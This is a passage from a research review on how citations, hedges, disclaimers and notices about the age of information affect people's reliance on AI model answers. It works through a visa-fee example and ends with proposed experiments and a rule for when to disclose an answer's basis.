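A link to the consulate's website beside "$60" gives the traveller a way to check the fee, but it may also make checking feel unnecessary. Studies of both effects seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Some asked people how much they trusted an answer, while others recorded whether people accepted it or how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an assistant's claims when they are right and rejecting or checking them when they are wrong, so a link that makes people trust every answer a little more doesn't achieve it.

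### Links and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. For some people, the software swapped the cited pages for random ones from other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

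These averages mix valid and random citations. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but an increase of 0.13 could easily be chance in a study of this size. The reason random citations would do worse is also unclear, because people saw only a number such as "1" unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance. If so, the overall rise of about 0.4 points is the better estimate of how a citation affects someone who doesn't look at the source.

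People who looked at the sources gave lower ratings, but people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, so looking may not have reduced their trust. Finding a random web address didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point trust scale. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points, a statistically clear but very small effect. People also spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references.

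The researchers then replaced one link per answer, using a broken link in five answers and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Because they altered only one link per answer, the result doesn't show how people would react if every reference were invented.

References raised trust even in an answer that Google got wrong. The answer, about how governments fight inflation, included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

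*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) also found small effects in an experiment where 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels about sources or confidence slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A traveller might not learn whether an answer was right until they reach the consulate.

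### Accepting right and wrong answers

To find out whether people rely on the right answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and record what people do with them, not just ask people how much they trust them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

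| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The useful comparison is down each column, which shows that explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want.

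But sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, sources raised average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those answers were wrong. Because sources also improved people's answers, a study that measured only confidence or only the answers would have missed one of these effects.

Explanations did help when they visibly contradicted themselves, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

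The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right with probability a, people's accuracy is

0.734a + 0.318(1 − a) with sources alone, and

0.799a + 0.231(1 − a) with sources and an explanation.

Adding an explanation to the sources helps people get more questions right overall if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. If people behaved as they did with Theta, an assistant that is right 90% of the time would lead them to get 74% of questions right with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. They would also accept 77% of the assistant's wrong answers instead of 68%. That trade-off may be acceptable for a question about a visa fee, but probably not for one about a child's medicine dose.

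A source can reassure trained professionals too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

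When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support the AI, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

These last figures come from just 48 decisions. The physicians always saw citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the AI's answer. A physician who found the answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it. Still, paying attention to support was sensible, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others.

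### Showing the passage

A link leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, which can take a while on a long page. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of saving people that effort. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 70% of the answers were right. One group could open the full article, another saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

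The researchers report how many answers people accepted and how many judgements were correct. These figures imply how people treated right and wrong answers. If people accept a share h of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3f, and

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f).

Solving for h and f gives the third and fourth columns below, which are approximate.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
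|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% | 81% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with an AI explanation accepted almost every right answer and missed most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI behind the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article.

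The researchers had told the explaining AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so this is close to a worst case. An AI told to argue both sides might mislead people less. People who saw the paragraphs also made mistakes, rejecting about one right answer in six. Some answers summarised several parts of an article, and three paragraphs may not have contained enough to confirm them.

The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the aids, so the results show how well people judge an answer when they look at the evidence, but not whether they would look.

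*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also found a benefit from evidence that is easy to inspect. It tested citations that open a small window showing the steps of a data analysis. People who saw these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. The citations also helped people spot incorrect claims better than computer code did, presumably because the steps were easier to read.

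Showing people more detailed evidence doesn't always change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer about scientific papers to its evidence. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered their stated trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on its answers. The test could have missed an effect on reliance, since the sample was small and several participants made few edits for lack of time.

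### Getting people to look

Developers can also ask people to check. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were using a new AI health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the answer against evidence, some could choose whether to press it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button.

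McVerry (2026) reports in a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Only people who pressed a button to check the information trusted the assistant less; seeing the icon wasn't enough. Nearly half of those given the choice to check did so.

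The required button gives better evidence than the optional one, because people who choose to check may already be suspicious. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button would also have confirmed good advice, or whether people would keep pressing it after a month of correct answers.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. This depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on whether the chatbot was right. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

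People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check, since people chose their own method and may have differed in other ways. A second model could also have learned the same outdated visa fee.

### How often people open links

In everyday use, people open very few of the links that AI systems cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 12,593 searches that produced an AI summary. People opened a link in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

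The experiments recorded much more checking, though they counted different actions.

| Setting | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary, Pew Research Center | Opening a link in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Chatbot answers with citations, Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers, and 42% of people at least once |
| Theta's answers with sources, Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 26% of answers, and 39% of people at least once |
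| ChatGPT, with 16 people thinking aloud, Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 64% |
| False health advice, Liao and Sundar | Pressing an optional button | Nearly half of people |

People may have checked more than 1% of Google's summaries, since someone could go straight to the consulate's website or run another search instead of clicking a link in the summary. Many searches also need no checking. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, so the difference Pew found between pages with summaries and ordinary search pages may not be due to the summaries themselves. Still, a designer can't assume that most people will open a link just because it is there.

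Paid participants may check more than ordinary users because researchers ask them to judge whether answers are right, which draws attention to possible errors. The rate of checking was highest when people had to think aloud. But participants may also check less because a mistake has no consequences for them. Kim and colleagues paid $3.75 regardless of how many questions people got right, so opening a source took time and earned no more money. Someone about to pay a visa fee in exact cash has much more reason to spend a minute checking the consulate's page.

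Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US AI users, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time. The experiments therefore probably show more checking than people do in casual searches, and may show less than they do for decisions that matter. Pew's data doesn't separate these two kinds of use.

Page design also affects whether people check an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI assistants and concluded that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations". A small citation number at the end of a sentence gives the traveller little idea whether the source is worth opening.

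### When a source helps

A source can improve people's judgement when they open it and find something that contradicts a wrong answer. It may mainly reassure people who don't open it. Whether a link helps overall therefore depends partly on how many people open it.

Suppose a link makes people who don't open it r percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and opening it makes people c points less likely to accept it. If a share q of people open the link, it reduces acceptance of wrong answers when

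qc > (1 − q)r, or q > r/(r + c).

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 80.5% of wrong answers without sources and 63.0% after opening one, a drop of about 17.5 percentage points. If seeing a link without opening it raised acceptance by 2 points, adding links would reduce overall acceptance of wrong answers once more than 10% of people opened them. At the 26% rate in that experiment, acceptance would fall by about 3 points. At the 1% rate for Google's summaries, it would rise by almost 2.

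The value of r is a guess. Studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral found that links raise stated trust, but they didn't record whether people then accepted more wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who left the sources unopened accepted 75.8% of wrong answers, a slightly smaller share than people who had no sources, so that figure shows no sign of reassurance. The value of c is also uncertain, because people who open sources may be more careful to begin with.

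If an assistant adds links mainly to correct answers, people are right to trust linked answers more. But audits have found that cited pages often don't support the claims beside them, and readers can't tell which ones do without opening the links.

Opening the link also helps less when the page contains the same error as the answer. Kim and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader could usually find the correct fact there. If the consulate's page still lists the old $60 fee, c is zero or negative, because a traveller who opens it ends up more certain of the wrong fee. The closest evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians. In 23 cases, the physicians began with the right answer and saw support for the AI's wrong one, and in 15 of those they gave up the right answer.

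None of these experiments was designed to test outdated pages, but one produced an example. Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname when they ran their study, but it had changed to Guyana by November 29. Anyone who checks "Suriname" against a page from before the change will find the same outdated answer there.

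## Do people discount an answer when told that its basis is old?

An assistant that names Suriname as the country with the most forest per person could add that its information is two years old. People can't know from this whether the answer has changed, so they have to judge how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date.

### How large the discount should be

Suppose an assistant answers two questions and adds the same notice to both: "My information on this is 18 months old." One answer names a country's prime minister, and the other gives the speed of light. A reader would be 98% sure of either answer if it were current. To adjust for age, the reader can use the ageing formula, which multiplies that confidence by exp(−λΔ). The table assumes that prime ministers stay in office for four years on average, visa fees last three years, and the speed of light never changes.

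| Stated age of the information | Prime minister | Visa fee | Speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 6 months | 86% | 83% | 98% |
| 18 months | 67% | 59% | 98% |
| 4 years | 36% | 26% | 98% |

When an answer's basis is 18 months old, the right discount is 31 percentage points for an answer about who the prime minister is and zero for one about the speed of light. A reader who takes 15 points off both ends up 83% sure of each, which is 16 points too high for the prime minister and 15 points too low for the speed of light. A larger uniform discount would reduce the first error but increase the second.

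The notice should also have less effect on readers who already suspected that the information was old. Suppose a reader thinks the assistant is equally likely to have looked up the prime minister today or recalled the name from information that is 18 months old. That reader should be 83% sure of the name before seeing the notice and 67% sure afterwards, a drop of about 16 points instead of 31. A small response to a notice can therefore be reasonable.

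Readers can also discount an answer twice for the age of its basis. If the assistant has already allowed for the age and says "67% sure", a reader who applies the formula again ends up only 46% sure.

### The missing experiment

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that showed people identical AI answers and varied only the stated age of the information, which would be needed to test whether people discount an answer because its basis is old. Such an experiment may exist in a journal that the searches didn't cover. The searches also didn't cover research on how people read dated news articles or guidelines, which could offer a hint.

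*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), lists 18 studies related to how people respond to AI errors. Researchers varied features including sources, explanations, highlighting and expressions of doubt, but not the age of the information. None of the studies varied the type of content either, so none compared people's responses to a fee with their responses to a physical constant.

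Experiments on hedges and general warnings are relevant, but they can't show whether people discount an answer when told that its basis is old. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is a direct signal to trust the answer less, whereas readers given a date have to work out for themselves whether they should.

### How people respond to hedges

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt when they have only the wording to judge an answer by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could accept an AI's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on the AI 4% of the time when its answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

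Hedges had a smaller effect in an experiment, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, that used full answers with links. The 404 people in it, most of whom had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some of the search engine's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

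| Type of hedge | Agreed with right answers, without and with the hedge | Agreed with wrong answers, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% and 89% | 56% and 48% |
| General | 95% and 83% | 67% and 52% |

Both hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, even though the AI's hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. One likely reason is that the hedges prompted some people to check. With the first-person hedge, the share who said they had used their own web search rose from 23% to 34%. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the hedges still did worse than people who had no AI.

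The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed doubt, 102 of 186 people said it had trouble with the question, for example because it found conflicting information. Old information isn't among the reasons the researchers list. A traveller who reads "I'm not sure" probably won't realise that the visa fee given is two years old.

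### What readers miss about a model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong.

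The researchers then varied the wording, so that an answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no reader saw only matched wording. The wording didn't improve the answers readers chose on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones.

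Matching the wording to the model's confidence also wouldn't solve the problem of outdated facts, because models are often confident about those too. Such a model would write "I am sure" even when it names a football club's former coach as the current one.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists who study advice-taking ask people for an estimate, show them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They then calculate

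weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a traveller guesses that a visa costs $40, an assistant says $80, and the traveller settles on $70. The weight is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75. If the assistant had added that its figure was four years old and the traveller had settled on $50, the weight would be 0.25. Researchers could measure the effect of stated age by comparing the average weight in groups that see different dates.

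They could also compare people's responses with an ideal. Let G be the variance of the errors in people's own guesses, A the variance of the errors in new advice, and D the variance that each year of change adds. If neither source tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

w = G ÷ (G + A + DΔ).

If the traveller's guesses are typically off by $20, new advice is off by $5, and the fee typically moves by $10 in a year, then G = 400, A = 25 and D = 100. The ideal weight is 0.94 for new advice and 0.48 for advice that is four years old. For the height of a mountain, D is almost zero, so advice loses almost no weight as it ages. Fees mostly rise, so the traveller should also expect an old figure to be too low.

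### Warnings on every answer

Many assistants show the same disclaimer with every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a disclaimer with 400 US adults. Participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might lack context.

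On the jar task, the disclaimer led people to give the advice less weight without helping them separate good advice from bad. On the logic questions, it significantly increased how often people switched to good advice relative to how often they switched to bad advice. But final answers did not improve significantly on either task. A cutoff notice might work as the disclaimer did on the jar task, making people trust every answer a little less.

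A disclaimer can also have no visible effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in three ambiguous cases. The students then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answers. They switched 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% when they didn't.

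The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice-taking, so a warning had limited room to lower their trust in it. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, because the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of switching or more than doubling them.

Warnings may lose any effect they have as people get used to them. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility, known as alarm fatigue, but their participants answered only four questions, usually in about ten minutes, and Kıyak and colleagues used only three cases. Neither experiment can show how people treat a notice after seeing it hundreds of times.

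There is still good reason to expect fatigue. In the earlier example, an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, including 84 of the 200 about changeable facts. If it puts an age notice on every answer, only 10% of the notices accompany an error. If it puts notices only on answers about changeable facts, 42% do, and the notices still cover 84 of the 100 errors. People therefore have more reason to keep reading the notices when only answers about changeable facts carry them.

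People need feedback to learn which notices matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received the correct answer after each round adjusted their reliance to an AI's accuracy over a few rounds. According to the paper, such prompt feedback may be rare in ordinary use. A traveller might not learn that a fee was out of date until weeks later, at the consulate, and might never discover other errors.

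More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading where an AI tended to fail. In another experiment they review, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. "Visa fees change often, and this one is from 2024" is closer to the first kind of warning, but neither experiment tested a statement about how old an answer's basis is.

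A notice can also get lost before people act on the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to do tasks that included planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the AI to give false details, such as wrong admission prices, to imitate errors that can come from outdated information. People who kept more of the errors often pasted whole paragraphs into their plans without editing them. None of the errors came with an age notice, but someone who copies a price without the sentence beside it could easily lose the date, particularly if the date appears only at the end of the answer.

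### What people think a cutoff date means

People can use a cutoff date sensibly only if they know roughly where an AI's answers come from. In a US poll described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought AI was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought it followed a prewritten script, and 6% thought a human wrote each answer. Only 28% chose the accurate description, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

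Someone who wrongly imagines that an AI model looks up answers in a database can still discount some of them correctly. They could take "my knowledge ends in June" to mean that the database was last updated in June, and be suitably wary of a fee that may have changed since. But they would probably expect every entry to be current up to June, so they would have no reason to suspect that the model had learned the fee from a page several years older.

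A cutoff makes less sense to people who think the assistant searches the web for every answer. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some ChatGPT users said it ran a live keyword search and combined the results. One believed that users' conversations became part of its knowledge base, which would suggest that it kept learning after its cutoff. The search explanation is closer to the truth now than in 2023, but users still need to know whether a particular answer came from a search.

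People may not realise that they misunderstand this. In the medical search experiment, participants rated their understanding of what the AI's answers were based on, and of when those answers might be wrong, at about 4 out of 5, whether or not the AI hedged. Some of this confidence may have been justified, since the answers came with links.

People also judge answers by whether they sound familiar. One participant in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) said that a chatbot's answer on one topic seemed "to agree with what I already knew". An outdated fee can easily seem right to a traveller who last applied in 2024 and remembers the same figure.

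Teaching people how language models work may help, but the evidence is mixed. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that improved people's understanding more than articles or videos did. It also cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which scores on questions about language models fell in every group, including those who used an interactive tutorial. *PatchLens*'s own comparison of two teaching tools, with 61 people, was inconclusive. A notice that depends on readers knowing what a training cutoff is will therefore fail for many of them. A notice such as "I haven't looked this up today" requires much less background knowledge.

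### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could vary both the stated age of an answer's basis and how quickly the fact changes. Participants would see answers about officeholders, visa fees, mountain heights and physical constants. For each answer, software would randomly describe the information as current, 18 months old or four years old, or give no date, and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Another group would see a general warning of similar length, to show whether people respond to the stated age or to any warning.

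Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately. Participants would therefore estimate the chance that each answer is right, check it if they wished, and then give a final answer. A browser extension could record whether they looked for another source and whether they found a current one. Participants should get a bonus for right answers and have limited time, so that they have to choose which answers to check.

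The estimates would reveal how quickly people think each kind of fact changes. If average confidence is c₀ when the information is current and c₁ when it is Δ years old, the rate people are using is

λ = ln(c₀ ÷ c₁) ÷ Δ.

Suppose confidence falls from 90% to 80% when the notice says the answer's basis is 18 months old. People are then discounting at a rate of about 0.08 a year, as if the fact stayed true for 13 years on average. That rate is too low for a claim about who is prime minister and too high for one about the speed of light. If people are as confident in undated answers as in the "current" ones, they probably assume undated answers are up to date.

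The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose about three-quarters of people accept a typical answer, and an 18-month notice reduces acceptance by 15 percentage points for officeholders and 5 points for constants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference, researchers would need roughly 590 independent judgements for each of the four combinations of fact type and notice, or about 2,400 in total. Asking each person about several facts would reduce the number of participants needed.

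Because the software assigns dates at random, some would be false, and the researchers would have to tell participants this afterwards. A follow-up study with real answers and their true ages would show whether the notices lead people to accept fewer outdated answers without rejecting more of the current ones.

The follow-up could also include a notice of how quickly the fact changes, such as "These fees usually change every three years." The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested needed more than a date to handle old documents sensibly, and people may too. To test for fatigue, researchers could run the follow-up for several weeks, showing half the participants age notices on every answer and the rest only on answers about changeable facts. They could then see whether the first group stops checking visa fees sooner.

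## When should an assistant state its basis, and in what words?

No one has run such an experiment yet, but developers still have to decide when to show age notices. They can start from the purpose of a notice, which is to help people decide whether to check a claim before acting on it.

### When a notice changes what someone should do

Suppose a claim has probability p of being wrong. Acting on it when it is wrong costs the user L, and checking it first costs C. If a check always finds the right answer, relying on the claim without checking costs pL on average, so the user should check when

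pL > C, or p > C/L.

The user doesn't know p and has to act on a guess, so stating the basis changes what the user should do only if the guess and the true p fall on opposite sides of C/L.

Suppose an assistant recalls a visa fee of $60, and the traveller assumes a 2% chance that this is wrong. The information is 13 and a half months old and such a fee lasts three years on average, so by the ageing formula the true chance is 31%. Looking up the fee takes a few minutes, which the traveller values at $1.

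| Loss if the fee is wrong | Threshold, C/L | Best choice if the risk is 2% | Best choice if the risk is 31% | Does a notice change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | Rely on it | Rely on it | No |
| $20 | 5% | Rely on it | Check | Yes |
| $200 | 0.5% | Check | Check | No |

With $20 at stake, relying on the fee costs $6.20 on average (0.31 × $20), so a $1 check saves $5.20. With $2 at stake, relying on it costs an average of 62 cents, less than the check. With $200 at stake, even a 2% risk justifies checking, so a careful traveller would check without a notice. In this example, a notice changes the best choice only for losses between about $3 and $50.

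Real travellers aren't always that careful. People open very few of the links in AI summaries, and someone with $200 at stake may not check without a reminder. When a mistake would be very costly, an assistant should recommend checking even if its information is recent.

Disclosure can also save people from needless checks. Suppose an outdated answer has misled the traveller before, so they now assume a 30% risk that the assistant is wrong. This time the assistant has just read on the consulate's website that the $60 fee applies until December 31, and the true risk is 1%. If it names the page and the date, the traveller may decide that a $20 loss is too unlikely to justify checking.

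These numbers are invented, and the rule assumes that the traveller cares only about average cost, that any wrong fee causes the same loss, and that the notice moves the traveller's estimate to exactly the right figure. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a traveller can't work out from "13 months old" that the risk is 31%. Checks can also fail. If a check finds the right answer with probability v, the threshold rises to C/(vL), which is 10% when $20 is at stake and the check works half the time.

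The rule also needs an estimate of what people assume when they are told nothing about a claim's basis. Two experiments with 2,140 US adults provide some evidence (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*). Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19, with different labels for the quality of the evidence or no label. People who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high". Those who saw "low" trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than those who saw no label.

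This suggests that people assume a claim has a good basis when its basis isn't stated, so an assistant should expect them to underestimate the risk that a fee it recalls from memory is wrong. The evidence is indirect, because the labels described the quality of medical research, not the age of an AI system's information.

### How much the assistant should volunteer

An assistant could disclose the basis by default. The main argument for this is that users know how much a mistake would matter to them and the assistant usually doesn't. Suppose nine out of ten people who ask about the visa fee are only curious, and the tenth has $20 at stake. If the curious ignore the disclosure and the tenth person checks the fee, the disclosure saves an average of 52 cents per reader. Reading it takes three seconds, which is worth less than 2 cents at $20 an hour. The assistant doesn't need to know who has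 money at stake, because each user can decide whether to check.

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide for AI products, gives another reason: people who know what data a system used can tell when they have important information that the system lacks.

The usual objection is that notices about a claim's basis add clutter. The few extra seconds of reading matter little, but a notice on every sentence would probably teach people to skip them all. Notices could also make people doubt true claims. In the visa example, the fee is still right 69% of the time, so most checks would only confirm it. Checking is worthwhile anyway when $20 is at stake, because the traveller can't know in advance whether the fee has changed. Doubt is needless when the risk is too small to justify checking, as with the height of a mountain.

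Doubt can also put people off good advice. In Schneider and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the "low" label were less likely to say they would wear eye protection than people who saw "high" (3.47 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). Wearing glasses is little trouble, so weak evidence may still be a good enough reason to do it. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) later reached a more reassuring conclusion about trust, stated in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

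A second option is to disclose the basis only when it could change a decision. Google PAIR recommends explaining the aspects of a system that affect trust and decisions. In its navigation app example, someone on a daily commute may not need to know how the app estimates the arrival time, but PAIR suggests telling someone going to an airport that the traffic data refreshes only once an hour. PAIR also warns that an explanation can distract users when a product already works as they expect, such as a phone camera that adjusts to the light.

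This keeps answers short, but the assistant has to guess the stakes, and they can change after it answers. A curious user may later copy the fee into a guide for 50 colleagues. The assistant may also underestimate the risk of error for the same reason that it got the fee wrong. A sensible assistant would consider the range of people who might ask the question and disclose the basis if a fair number of them would act differently if they knew it. If the user then says, "I'll bring $60 in cash", the stakes are clearer, and the assistant should mention the fee's basis if it hasn't already.

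A third option is to search first and say less. If an assistant could look up the fee but only writes "please check with the consulate", it leaves the user with work it could have done and lets the developer shift the blame for any mistake to the user. Similarly, ODNI's ICD 203 tells US intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Searching can be worthwhile even when a manual check isn't. Suppose a search costs 10 cents, including the user's wait, and cuts the risk of error from 31% to 4%. With only $2 at stake, the search saves 54 cents on average. With $20 at stake, the remaining 4% risk is below the 5% threshold, so the traveller can rely on the answer. With $200 at stake, the traveller should still check, and needs to know which page the assistant used.

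An assistant may not have a search tool, and a search can return an outdated page or an old copy of the right one. The age of the source therefore matters for searched answers too. The assistant can usually describe that source more briefly and accurately than the basis of something it remembers, because a log can show which page it opened.

Any of these approaches can lead to false precision. "This fee dates from June 2026" sounds exact, but June 2026 may only be the model's training cutoff, and the source of the fee in its training data may be older. An assistant can avoid this by stating only what it can support: "I haven't looked this up, and my training data ends in June 2026."

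### A working rule

The best parts of these approaches fit together as follows:

1. If a search is available and costs less than it is likely to save the user, search first.
2. Estimate the remaining risk of error from the kind of fact, the age of the information and any disagreement between sources.
3. State the basis and its age if this would lead a fair number of the people who might ask to check a claim they would otherwise accept, or to skip a needless check.
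4. If a mistake could cause serious harm, recommend a check regardless of age, or decline to give the figure without a reliable source.
5. If the user asks where a claim came from, always answer, and say which parts of the answer are uncertain.

Rough estimates are enough for the first four steps. An assistant can recognise that visa fees change and that some travellers pay in cash without calculating a 31% risk. But it has to recognise which of its claims can change, and models do this better when asked directly than when they are just answering a question. A developer could therefore add a separate check that searches the draft answer for claims about prices, rules and officeholders.

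### How other professions describe their sources

Intelligence analysts, medical guideline panels and journalists report conclusions to people who often can't inspect the evidence. Each group has its own way of describing that evidence separately from the conclusion.

ODNI's ICD 203 gives US analysts seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts can also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, such as "moderate confidence", but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. They should explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change it. An assistant following these rules might write: "The fee is probably still $60. I know it only from training data that ends in June. A newer fee notice from the consulate would settle it."

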